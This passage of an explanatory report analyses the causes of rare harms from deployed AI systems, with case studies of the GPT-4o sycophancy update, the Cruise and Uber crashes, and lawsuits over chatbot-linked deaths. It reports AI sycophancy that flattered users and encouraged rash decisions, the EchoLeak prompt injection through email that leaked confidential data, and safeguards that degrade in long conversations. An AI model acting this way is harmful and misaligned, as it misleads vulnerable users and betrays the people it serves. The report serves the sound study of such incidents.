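# Breaking Down the Causes of Rare Harms from Deployed AI Systems

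## What is a rare harm from an AI system, and what does it mean to break down its causes?

A rare harm from a deployed AI system is an injury, loss or other damage that results from only a tiny share of the system's uses. "Deployed" means that people rely on the system outside its developer's tests, for example by asking a chatbot about their medication or riding in a driverless car. These harms often escape testing, and they usually result from several conditions coinciding, each harmless on most days, rather than from a single broken part. Breaking down the causes of such a harm means finding those conditions and the order in which they took effect, then estimating how much difference each one made.

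### AI incidents, AI hazards and near misses

Much of the work on AI harms builds on definitions from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI incidents and related terms*, define an AI incident as an event or series of events that results in harm, whether directly or indirectly, through the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system. Four kinds of harm qualify:

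- injury to people's health, including their mental health
- disruption of critical infrastructure
- violations of human rights, or of laws that protect fundamental, labour and intellectual property rights
- harm to property, communities or the environment

An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". The term "use" includes misuse. A malfunction can arise between two AI systems as well as inside one.

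Definitions of an AI incident differ on whether to include near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not. Perset and Aranda class a near miss as an AI hazard, so under the OECD scheme it is not an AI incident. Similarly, a working definition from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026), limits "AI-induced incidents" to cases where the system "caused harm". By contrast, Garris's *Role of ISO/IEC 25870* presents a draft international standard whose definition covers any event that "results or can result in harm", including near misses. Reporting laws also differ on this point, as *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) shows by comparing the definitions now in use.

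The AI Incident Database, a public archive of reported cases, counts near harm as an incident only if something outside the system prevented the outcome (Atherton and McGregor, 2026, *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*). A robot that moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power qualifies, but one that detects its own abnormal movement and shuts down usually does not, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed. (A safeguard is any technical or human measure meant to prevent, detect or limit a harm.) This rule is sensible for an archive of harms, but it leaves out cases that would help researchers study causes. If a safeguard stops 99 dangerous events out of 100, those 99 are probably the best available evidence on how the hundredth came about. Aviation and other mature high-risk fields collect reports of near misses systematically, but Sidhu and colleagues found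 no widely adopted equivalent for AI.

### Rate and exposure

"Rare" describes a rate per use. It does not describe how often the harm happens in the world, which depends also on exposure: the amount of use, or the people and property, that a possible failure can reach. For a harm that strikes one use at a time, the relation is a multiplication:

expected harms = rate per use × number of uses

If a chatbot causes one harm per million conversations, someone who starts ten conversations a day would wait about 270 years, on average, to be harmed. At the same rate, a chatbot that handles a billion conversations a day would cause an average of 1,000 harms every day.

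The 1,000 is a daily average. If the harms occurred independently, nearly every day would have between 900 and 1,100. If they shared a trigger, such as a server outage, the average could stay the same while most days had far fewer harms and a few had far more.

Exposure also depends on how many people could be harmed, which a count of conversations doesn't measure. The OECD's *Name it to tame it* gives the example of a chemical plant, where a possible explosion is a greater risk if many people live nearby. Similarly, a wrong answer about drug doses could harm more people in a hospital than in a trivia game.

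Small differences in rate therefore matter a great deal at scale. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) applies the same multiplication to large language models (LLMs), the kind of model behind chatbots, and reports that models with similar benchmark scores can differ tenfold or more in how many failures to expect in deployment. The result depends on what counts as a failure. A strict definition counts only harmful answers, while broader ones also count gibberish or answers where the model should have refused. A failure causes harm only if a person or another system acts on the bad answer.

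Most public records lack data on exposure. Atherton and McGregor warn against reading incident counts as safety rates without a defensible figure for exposure, since a product with many recorded incidents may just have many users. Incidents are also hard to count. Sidhu and colleagues list as an open problem whether a failure that recurs, or that harms many people through one model, is one incident or many. The chatbot above, for example, could be counted as causing 1,000 incidents a day or one ongoing incident.

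### Why testing misses rare failures

Suppose a developer runs n test conversations, sees no failures, and wants to know how high the true failure rate could still be. If each conversation fails independently with probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to rule out any p that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 and taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) ≈ −p, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/n.

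Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it has long been used in medicine. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons who had not yet seen a disastrous complication in a procedure and might conclude that none could occur. They say the rule is valid for n above 30.

To rule out a failure rate of one in a million, a developer needs about three million trials without a failure. With 10,000 such trials, the developer can rule out only rates above three in 10,000, which at a billion conversations a day still allows as many as 300,000 failures daily. If the true rate is one in a million, a test of 10,000 conversations has about a 1% chance of finding even one failure. Dorman and Gillman (2026) conclude more generally in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that events nobody observed during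 development are likely to become prominent in deployment.

Three million trials may be practical with a machine that answers in seconds, but the rule also requires the tester to notice every failure. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to weighing evidence on the harms of medical treatments, recommends asking how thorough the detection was whenever zero events are reported. If an automatic checker catches only half of the dangerous answers, the bound doubles to 6/n.

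The harder requirement is that the test conversations resemble real ones. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) compared harmful queries with rewordings by another model, Grok-3. Rewording alone could shift the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. Three million runs of the same few thousand prompts are therefore weak evidence about phrasings that nobody tried.

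One remedy is to test on real traffic. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) describes a method in which a model continues conversations sampled from past use. This makes the test much closer to deployment, though new applications, new connected tools, world events and the season can change what people ask. The method finds only the failures that occur in the sampled conversations, and the paper recommends other techniques for the tail, the rare and extreme end of the distribution of outcomes.

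Such techniques exist, and the best of them estimate small probabilities with far fewer trials than brute force would need. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* reports accurate approximations of the risk on queries outside the test set, but these still depend on an assumption about what people will ask. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) estimated the chance that a model would consume extreme amounts of computing resources, for ten open-weight models (whose parameters anyone can download) and two leading commercial-grade ones. The estimates varied substantially with the model and the set of prompts, so a system's failure rate can change when people use it differently.

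### The vocabulary of causes, in one invented case

Suppose a company selling cleaning products runs a support chatbot. When a customer asks a question about a product, a program looks up the product's safety sheet and passes both to a language model. The model drafts an answer. A filter then compares the draft with the safety sheet and blocks anything that contradicts it.

Occasionally the lookup service is overloaded and returns nothing. The program still passes the question to the model without a warning, and the filter lets the draft through because it has nothing to compare it with. This does no damage for ordinary questions, because the model doesn't need a safety sheet to explain how to get wine out of a carpet. But during one overload, a customer asks whether two of the products can go into the same bucket. The model answers yes, and the customer mixes them, breathes the fumes and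 ends up in hospital.

If one lookup in a thousand fails, one question in a thousand is of this unusual kind, and the two are independent, then a million conversations divide as follows.

| Lookup | Question | Conversations per million | Dangerous answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| works | ordinary | 998,001 | no |
| fails | ordinary | 999 | no |
| works | unusual | 999 | no |
| fails | unusual | 1 | yes |

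Testers could ask 10,000 unusual questions with the lookup working and 10,000 ordinary questions with it switched off, and find nothing wrong. If a product recall sent thousands of worried customers to the chatbot at once, overloads and unusual questions would both become common in the same hour, and the dangerous combination would occur far more often than the table's one-in-a-million figure.

A contributing factor is a condition or event that made the harm more likely or worse, whether or not it was enough to cause the harm alone. The failed lookup, the unusual question, the program's failure to stop or give a warning, and the customer's trust in the answer were all contributing factors. The OECD's reporting form, described in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025), uses the term only for cases where the AI system played a secondary role,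 and lists "direct cause" separately. The wider sense suits the study of causes better because it doesn't require deciding in advance which factor was the main one.

The proximate cause is the contributing factor closest in time to the harm. Strictly, that is the customer mixing the two products, though an investigator who looks only at the AI system would name the model's wrong answer. Either one explains little by itself. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) makes the same point about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks by using software tools. The agent's error is closest to the incident, but it results from how developers built the system and the conditions in which it was used. In one of the paper's examples, which is similar to the cleaning-products case but less serious, a support agent sometimes cannot reach a customer's order history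 and gives generic advice instead.

A root cause is an underlying factor whose removal is expected to prevent recurrence. The overload is a poor candidate because lookups can fail for other reasons. A better candidate is that the program answers even without a safety sheet, since this kind of harm would stop if it refused. But someone could then ask why the engineers wrote it that way and find that nobody had specified what should happen when a lookup failed, perhaps because the launch was rushed. Where to stop is partly a choice, and it usually depends on what the people asking can change.

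The overload made the filter fail and also left the model without the safety sheet, so the company lost both of its protections against a dangerous answer at the same time. A common cause is a single factor, like this overload, that makes several safeguards or systems fail together.

A counterfactual is what would have happened if one factor had been different, including whatever else would have changed as a result. If the lookup had worked, the filter would have had something to check and would have worked too, so the counterfactual has to include both changes. Atherton and McGregor use a rough counterfactual to decide whether AI was involved in a case at all, asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. This test is practical, but it can miss the system's involvement when something else would have led to the same harm. If the customer had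 also read the same bad advice on a website and would have followed it anyway, removing either the chatbot's answer or the website alone would not have prevented the harm.

Factors interact when their combined effect on the risk is larger or smaller than the sum of their separate effects. In the table, neither a failed lookup nor an unusual question adds danger alone, but together they put someone in hospital. Preventing either one would have prevented the whole harm, so it makes little sense to call each half of the cause. Measuring how much each factor matters in such cases requires special methods.

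### Three questions inside "why did it happen?"

People who ask why the customer was hurt may want to know what happened in this case. The answer is a sequence of events: the lookup failed at a certain minute, the program sent the question on, and the model output "yes". Logs and testimony can support this account, and it may be complete without statistics.

They may instead want to know what raises the rate of such harms in general. Finding out takes data from many conversations, or experiments, and the answer can differ from what caused any one case. For example, questions in Portuguese might lead to dangerous answers twice as often as questions in English. That would be worth fixing, but it wouldn't explain why a customer who wrote in English got a dangerous answer. A freak event can also completely explain one harm but have almost no effect on the rate.

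Or they may be asking who is to blame. Blame depends on duties and on what people could reasonably have foreseen, and a causal account doesn't establish either. The customer's own act was the proximate cause, but few would blame the customer. Atherton and McGregor note that calling an AI system "implicated" in a harm does not mean that the system was solely responsible or that its developer broke the law. They also warn editors about hindsight bias, the tendency to treat a risk as obvious once its outcome is known. The rest of this report covers how to reconstruct particular cases and how to find what raises the rate of harm, and it leaves blame to the courts.

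## Which factors combine to produce these harms?

Researchers have drawn up several overlapping lists of the factors behind AI incidents. Some focus on the model, while others also cover the people and companies around it. An investigator who relies on one list can easily overlook factors it leaves out.

### System factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors

Ezell and colleagues borrowed from the way investigators study human error in fields such as aviation to build their list of contributing factors for AI agents. They sort the factors into three groups.

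System factors are features of the agent that stay the same from one use to the next, so a single defect can cause a whole class of incidents. There are four main kinds:

- Training and feedback data, meaning the examples and ratings that shape the model. If people give high ratings to answers that agree with them, training on those ratings can produce a flatterer.
- Learning methods, the procedures that turn those data into changes in the model. Further training on one task can make a model lose something it had learned earlier.
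- The system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the developer places before every conversation. In May 2025 a change to the system prompt of Grok, a chatbot from the company xAI, led it to bring up an alleged genocide in South Africa in unrelated conversations.
- Scaffolding, the ordinary program code that assembles the model's inputs, passes its requests to tools and filters its outputs.

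Contextual factors are the conditions of a particular use:

- The task may be vague, conflict with other instructions, or need more time or computing power than the agent has.
- Tools may be broken, unavailable or more powerful than the task requires. One agent with remote access to its user's computer made changes that the user hadn't intended and left the machine unusable.
- Information may be missing, false or malicious. In a prompt injection, an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email, and the model follows them as if they came from the user.

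Cognitive errors are visible mistakes in what the agent does with its inputs. Ezell and colleagues divide them into errors of observation, understanding, decision-making and action execution, and give the example of a coding assistant adding card payments to a website. It might overlook existing code and plan a duplicate (observation), or miss that subscriptions require repeat billing (understanding). It might build its own card form when a safer ready-made one exists (decision-making), or leave out error-handling code (action execution). They use "cognitive" to describe behaviour and do not assume that agents think as people do.

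The three groups form a chain in which system and contextual factors lead to cognitive errors. In the cleaning-products case from the previous section, the failed lookup was a contextual factor because a tool was unavailable. The scaffolding let the program continue without a safety sheet, which was a system factor. The model's "yes" was a cognitive error because it drew a conclusion from too little information.

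The groups overlap. For example, a reward function, which scores a model's answers during training, is part of the system, but it also specifies the task. Ezell and colleagues advise placing such a factor wherever it is most useful for finding a fix, or in both groups. This is sensible for someone repairing a system, but it means that two careful analysts can sort the same incident differently, so tallies of "system" and "contextual" causes depend partly on who did the sorting.

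Cognitive errors are the hardest for outsiders to establish. Ezell and colleagues apply their framework to EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. Researchers found that an email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything, and Microsoft fixed the problem after they reported it. The scaffolding evidently failed to filter out the email or block the leak. But the model may have mistaken the hidden commands for a user's request, or it may have recognised them as malicious and complied anyway. These two errors probably need different repairs, and telling them apart would require logs that Microsoft has not made public. Even a written record of the model's reasoning might not show which error occurred, because such records don't always match the process that produced the answer.

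### Two other ways of sorting causes

An older scheme, the Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy, works from much thinner evidence. Pittaras and McGregor (2022) designed it for the AI Incident Database and presented it in *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, where "open source" means publicly reported. An annotator first labels the system's goal, such as translation, which news reports nearly always reveal. The annotator then uses earlier incidents with the same goal, along with expert knowledge, to infer which technology the system used. From the technology, the annotator infers technical causes of failure in a similar way. One such cause is "concept drift", in which the world changes after training and the model's knowledge goes out of date. The annotator marks each label as "known" or "potential".

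In the first 41 incidents, annotators assigned an average of 3.78 technical failure causes per incident. This is weak evidence that factors combine, because about 51% of all labels were only "potential". Those labels include goals, which are nearly always known, so the share of uncertain labels among the failure causes was probably higher. The method also risks circularity, because a guess about one translation system can become part of the evidence for a guess about the next.

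A technical label may also explain too little to be useful. Annotators attributed a Korean chatbot's offensive remarks about minorities to "distributional bias", roughly a skew in its data. Ezell and colleagues point out that fuller records could show, for example, whether the company's instructions to its human raters caused the skew.

Hoffmann (2025), in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm*, looks instead at the route from deployment to harm. Her report, for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University, distinguishes six mechanisms. In three of them someone intends harm: a developer builds a harmful system, a user misuses a harmless one, or an attacker compromises it. The other three are unintentional:

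- AI failures, which include errors, malfunctions and biased output
- failures of human oversight, in which a person who should catch the system's mistakes does not
- integration harm, in which a system works as intended but does damage in the setting where someone has placed it

Several mechanisms can operate in one incident. In a random sample of 200 incidents from the AI Incident Database, Hoffmann linked 89 to AI failures. One case shows how a failure and poor oversight can combine. The testing organisation ETS used voice recognition to catch people who had taken an English test for someone else. The software flagged 97% of recordings as suspicious, which should have been a warning. ETS required two staff members to agree before invalidating a result, but it still invalidated more than half of the flagged tests, and the British government cancelled visas on that basis. Hoffmann thinks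 the reviewers probably gave the software's results too much weight. If so, the human check was much less independent of the software than it appeared.

Applied to the cleaning-products case, the three schemes would give answers of very different detail.

| Scheme | What it sorts | The cleaning-products case |
|---|---|---|
| Ezell and colleagues | conditions and errors leading to an incident | unavailable tool, scaffolding that carries on regardless, conclusion from too little information |
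| Pittaras and McGregor | goal, technology and technical failure causes | customer support, language model, some fault in handling missing data |
| Hoffmann | route from deployment to harm | AI failure |

### What the lists underrate

None of these answers includes the customer. The framework of Ezell and colleagues covers users mainly through their requests and the tools they provide. It has no category for their age, health or loneliness, or for how many hours they have been talking to the system. Hoffmann pays more attention to people, but mostly as supervisors, such as drivers who stop watching the road because the car usually steers well. That doesn't cover people who ask a chatbot for comfort, because they aren't supervising it.

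Organisational decisions are also easy to miss. The aviation scheme that Ezell and colleagues cite, the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System, has four levels, and the top two are organisational influences and unsafe supervision. Their own three groups start lower, at the design of the agent, so a rushed launch would appear only through its results, such as an untested filter. Pittaras and McGregor labelled only technical causes, though they planned to add other perspectives later.

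Several of Hoffmann's cases show why organisations matter. NarxCare, a tool used in the United States, scores patients' risk of misusing opioids. Doctors can overrule the score, which was meant as a safeguard. But in some states the police can see their prescribing data without a warrant, and doctors who fear for their licences follow the score closely. As a result, some patients have struggled to get medicine they need. Legal pressure weakened the safeguard without any change to the software. Commercial pressure can have a similar effect. Starbucks used a scheduling system that cut costs by matching shifts to predicted trade, so employees' hours kept changing at short notice.

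Companies usually keep their records of these pressures private, whereas anyone who uses the product may be able to see a software fault. Published accounts, including those of the three cases below, are therefore likely to understate organisational causes.

### The GPT-4o sycophancy update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model markedly more sycophantic. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a model's single-minded pursuit of human approval. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had flattered users, fed their anger and encouraged rash decisions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring an earlier version the next day. ChatGPT had 500 million users a week at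 the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days exposed a very large number of people to the update.

OpenAI trains such models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The relative weight of each signal affects how the model behaves. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One of them added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

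An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal scores a flattering answer 2 points below a candid one, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.8. The flattering answer still trails by 1.2 points with one change and by 0.4 with two. With all three it leads by 0.4, and training starts to favour it. Although their effects on the score add up, the changes interact in their effect on behaviour, because training favours whichever answer scores higher. A team that tested the changes one at a time would never see training favour the flattering answer. The real changes were not all reward signals, so the actual process was certainly more complicated.

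OpenAI had several checks that might have stopped the launch. The model did well on automated tests of its behaviour, but none of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Users seemed to like the model in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

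The training and the A/B test both relied on users' immediate reactions, including thumbs-up ratings, and people sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them. A model that had learned to please users would therefore tend to do well in the test meant to catch its faults. OpenAI doesn't put it this way, but from its account, the appeal of agreeable answers seems to have both pushed the model towards sycophancy and weakened a safeguard.

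The sequence of release, complaint and rollback is well documented, and it supports the claim that the update as a whole changed the model's behaviour. The contribution of each factor is an inference. OpenAI presents it as an early assessment and describes no experiment in which it retrained the model with one change left out. It is even more cautious about memory, saying that it has seen memory worsen sycophancy in some cases but has no evidence of a broad effect.

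The commercial motive is disputed. In a New York Times investigation, reprinted by Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees said that users of the winning version, known internally as HH, were more likely to come back every day. The Decoder, summarising the same investigation, reports that the team responsible for the model's tone warned against the release and that managers approved it to prioritise engagement. OpenAI says that the warning was milder and that it misread what users wanted. In both accounts, favourable metrics outweighed the testers' doubts.

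In its two statements, OpenAI mentions distress and risks to mental health but does not identify anyone the update injured. On that evidence alone, the update was an AI hazard rather than an AI incident.

### The Cruise robotaxi crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023 a driverless taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and then dragged her about 20 feet. Its operator, Cruise, was a subsidiary of General Motors. Cruise (2024) later gave a California regulator a report on its handling of the crash, with a partly redacted technical investigation by Exponent, an engineering consultancy that Cruise had hired. The main events, timed from the moment the taxi hit the pedestrian, were these:

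| Seconds | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 | The pedestrian steps into the crosswalk against a "Do Not Walk" signal. |
| −4.7 | Having crossed the taxi's lane, she stops in the next lane, in the path of a Nissan with a human driver. |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at about 21.7 mph without braking. |
| −0.78 | She lands in the taxi's lane. The taxi is travelling at 18.4 mph, about 21.5 feet from the point of impact. |
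| −0.25 | The taxi's software sends its first braking and steering commands. |
| 0 | The taxi hits her at 18.6 mph. |
| +1.78 | The taxi stops with her underneath. |
| +1.83 | It starts moving again and reaches 7.7 mph. |
| +5.8 | The software registers abnormal wheel rotation and orders a stop. |
| +8.8 | The taxi comes to rest. |

Exponent concluded that no single root cause could explain the whole event, and it analysed the collision and the dragging separately.

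Exponent ranked the Nissan first among the causes of the collision because it threw the pedestrian into the taxi's path. It also named as a contributing factor the taxi software's failure to account for the possibility that she would end up back in the taxi's lane. The software had predicted paths for the pedestrian and the Nissan that were consistent with a crash between them, but it checked those paths only for conflicts with the taxi's route.

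Whether the taxi could have avoided her is disputed. Exponent estimated that a human driver would need 2.0 to 3.0 seconds to react to an unexpected hazard at night and another 1.1 to 1.2 seconds to brake. A human would therefore have needed at least 3.1 seconds, but only 2.9 passed between the two collisions. A computer can react faster, and Exponent calculated that a brake command 0.78 seconds before impact would have prevented contact. The pedestrian landed in the lane at almost exactly that moment, so a taxi that responded only to her landing would have had to brake almost instantly. A command at any point in the preceding two seconds, in response to the Nissan hitting her, would apparently have been enough. This is hard to reconcile with Exponent's statement that the collision might have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the first crash.

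Koopman (2024), a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, draws a harsher conclusion from the same data in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*. Koopman notes that the taxi gained about 8 mph while the pedestrian was crossing its lane, because the software predicted that she would be gone by the time the taxi arrived. In Koopman's view, a slower approach and earlier braking could have prevented the impact or made it less severe.

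The causes of the dragging are clearer. The software was programmed to make an emergency stop after a frontal collision with a pedestrian, but to pull over to the outermost lane after a side collision. It used its latest tracking data to locate the impact. By then the pedestrian was so close that the lidars, sensors that measure distance with lasers, could detect only her raised leg, which pointed towards the next lane. The software therefore recorded a side collision and began to pull over.

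Even after that choice, the taxi should have stayed where it was, because it was already in the outermost lane. But its map mislabelled the edge of the lane, so the software didn't recognise the spot as an acceptable place to stop and drove on. Exponent calls the side-collision error the root cause and the map error a contributing factor. If its account is right, correcting either error would probably have kept the taxi still. The two errors interacted like the failed lookup and the unusual question in the cleaning-products case, so the label "root cause" is little guide to which mattered more.

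Exponent found no evidence of a hardware failure or software fault. The additional injury was caused by a safeguard that moves a damaged car out of traffic. Another safeguard, wheel monitoring, limited the injury. Without it, according to Koopman, the taxi might have dragged the pedestrian for up to 100 feet. The faulty map could fit two of Ezell and colleagues' categories. It was contextual because it was information the taxi relied on in one place, but it was also part of the system that Cruise deployed.

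The role of organisational factors mostly has to be inferred. Cruise's remote staff had no chance to intervene, because the taxi set off again about a twentieth of a second after stopping and had already begun its pullover when they connected. Koopman argues that Cruise removed human safety drivers from its cars too early, and suggests that public anger over stalled robotaxis may have encouraged a design that cleared the road quickly. This is plausible, but neither investigation could confirm it, because Cruise's safety culture was outside their scope. Koopman also advises readers to assume that the two reports present Cruise as favourably as possible.

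The first public accounts each left out a large part of the explanation. Early news reports blamed the taxi and didn't mention the Nissan. Cruise corrected them by pointing to the Nissan but left out the dragging, even after its leaders knew about it. The company also omitted the dragging from a report to NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, and in 2024 it agreed to pay a $500,000 fine, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). NHTSA found the same omission in two reports. Anyone studying the crash from those documents would have missed both errors that led to the dragging.

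### Deaths after long chatbot conversations

The April update was in use for only a few days, but some people had been talking to ChatGPT for months. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), another reprint of the New York Times investigation, reports that OpenAI's leaders began to receive puzzling emails in March 2025 from users who believed the chatbot understood them as no person ever had. Several families have since sued OpenAI over the deaths of relatives who had confided in ChatGPT. The factors at issue are the user's vulnerability, the length of the conversations, the model's agreeableness and the weakening of its safeguards.

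OpenAI has acknowledged the last of these in general terms. In its August 2025 statement *Helping people when they need it most*, OpenAI wrote that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might direct someone to a crisis line at first but give an answer that breaks its own rules many messages later.

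OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, published in October 2025, estimates that in a given week about 0.15% of active users have conversations that include explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, about 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users that month, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people. These figures estimate how many users are at risk, but they don't show how many the chatbot harmed, since many would have been in crisis without it and some may have found it helpful.

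Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. They allege that ChatGPT became his closest confidant, validated his despair and drew him away from his family. They also allege that OpenAI's monitoring flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm content, but that the system never ended the conversations. They later amended the complaint to allege that OpenAI had loosened its rules for conversations about suicide to keep users engaged.

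In its November 2025 court answer, OpenAI denied responsibility and attributed the harm at least in part to misuse. It argued that Raine had shown serious risk factors for years before he used ChatGPT, that the chatbot had urged him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had broken OpenAI's terms of use, partly by getting around ChatGPT's protections.

Much of this dispute is about how to interpret events rather than whether they happened. Raine was already vulnerable, but the chatbot could still have contributed to his death. Its 100 suggestions to seek help show that one safeguard was operating, but not that it was adequate. The open question is whether he would have lived if the system had ended the conversations or alerted someone. OpenAI released the April sycophancy update two weeks after his death, so that update played no part, and if agreeableness contributed, it was that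 of earlier versions.

The four factors probably reinforce one another. Someone who is isolated or distressed may talk to a chatbot for longer, an agreeable model gives that person a reason to continue, and the safeguards become less reliable as the conversation goes on. Suppose that one conversation in 1,000 involves a user in crisis and that one in 1,000 is long enough to weaken the safeguards. If the two were independent, both would occur in one conversation in a million. If one in ten conversations with users in crisis were that long, both would occur 100 times as often. This link also makes the evidence harder to interpret, because a long conversation may be a sign of worsening distress as well as a cause of it.

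Seven more lawsuits against OpenAI followed in November 2025, four of them over suicides. Families have also sued Character.AI, whose chatbots play fictional characters. One plaintiff is the mother of a 14-year-old boy who died in 2024. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle her case and several others, so no trial will determine whether the chatbots contributed to those deaths.

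## How do investigators reconstruct what led to one incident?

Investigators usually start with a timeline, then need a method for deciding which events and conditions on it mattered. The choice of method affects what they find. The first pedestrian death involving a self-driving car is a good case for comparing methods because its causes are unusually well documented. On the evening of 18 March 2018, in Tempe, Arizona, a test car run by Uber hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, 49, as she pushed her bicycle across the road.

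The official account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB). The NTSB is an independent US agency that investigates transport accidents to prevent more of them, and it does not assign blame. The car was still in development, but Uber was testing it on public roads at up to 45 mph, and its test cars had driven that route about 50,000 times. By December 2018, Uber had changed most of the design and practices described here.

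### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo that Uber had fitted with its own sensors and driving software. One employee, the vehicle operator, sat at the wheel to take over in an emergency. The software's records give this sequence:

| Seconds before impact | Label for Herzberg | What the software predicted or did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | No predicted path |
| 5.2 | other | Stationary |
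| 4.2 | vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | Moving along the lane next to the car's |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or moving along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | Moving along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | Stationary and partly in the car's lane, so the software plans to steer around her |
| 1.2 | bicycle | Fully in the car's path; a one-second hold on braking begins |
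| 0.2 | bicycle | The hold ends, an alert sounds and the software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | | The operator takes the wheel |
| 0 | | The car hits her at 39 mph |

The software tracked Herzberg for more than five seconds without ever labelling her a pedestrian. Each time it changed her label, it discarded her earlier positions, so it couldn't tell which way she was moving. It treated anything labelled "other" as stationary, and it generally predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane would continue along that lane. A steady "pedestrian" label might have solved this problem, because the software could then have projected her path from her movement. But its designers had not accounted for people who cross away from a crosswalk.

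The delay in braking was deliberate. Uber's engineers had limited the software's braking to 0.71 g (71% of the acceleration due to gravity) and restricted how quickly the braking could build up. If avoiding a collision needed more than that, the software delayed braking for one second so that it could check the hazard was real or the operator could take over. The operator got no warning when this second began. If the software still couldn't prevent the collision within its limits when the second ended, it sounded an alert and slowed gently. It never braked hard just to make a collision less severe. Uber designed the software this way to prevent false alarms from causing violent, unnecessary manoeuvres.

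The NTSB's figures allow a rough estimate of how much this design mattered. When the software recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph (19.3 metres per second) and was about 22.3 metres from the point of impact. The deceleration needed to stop in a given distance is the speed squared divided by twice the distance:

19.3² ÷ (2 × 22.3) ≈ 8.4 m/s² ≈ 0.85 g

That is above the software's limit but below the 0.92 g that police calculated the car could achieve on that road. Immediate full braking might just have avoided her, but brakes need a moment to take hold, so a much slower impact is more likely. Removing only the delay would have helped little because the software still couldn't have braked hard enough, and neither would raising only the limit, because just 0.2 seconds remained when the delay ended. Together, the two design choices made a collision at nearly full speed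 almost certain once the software had recognised the danger so late.

The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber had both switch off whenever its software was driving, because the Volvo's radar and Uber's used the same frequencies and might have interfered with each other, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands.

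The operator was looking down from about six seconds before impact until about one second before. She told investigators she had been using the tablet that displayed the car's status, but the tablet's log showed no such activity. Records from a video service showed her account streaming a television programme throughout the trip. Cabin video showed her looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving on public roads.

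The early video evidence was misleading. Dawid (2018) reports in *Failure of Automated Driving Technology Blamed for First Pedestrian Fatality* that Tempe's police chief watched video from the car and concluded that the crash was probably "unavoidable", while several experts who saw it disagreed. In the video, Herzberg appears out of darkness about two seconds before impact. But when police returned at the same hour with the same car, an officer could see a colleague dressed like her from 637 feet away. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin to respond.

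### Five whys and the chain of events

The simplest method is to ask why the harm happened, then ask why about each answer. Toyota popularized a version of this in its factories as the "five whys", although the number is only a guide. Applying the method to the Tempe crash produces at least two chains of answers.

| | Following the operator | Following the software |
|---|---|---|
| Why did the car hit her? | The operator didn't brake in time. | The software didn't brake in time. |
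| Why? | She was watching her phone. | It recognised the danger late and then held back. |
| Why? | The car usually drove itself without trouble, so she had stopped paying attention. | It kept losing her earlier positions and made no allowance for people crossing there. |
| Why? | Hardly anyone checked whether operators were watching the road. | Uber's engineers relied on the operator to cover such gaps. |
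| Why? | Uber had no safety department to insist on checks. | Uber had no adequate process for assessing the risk. |

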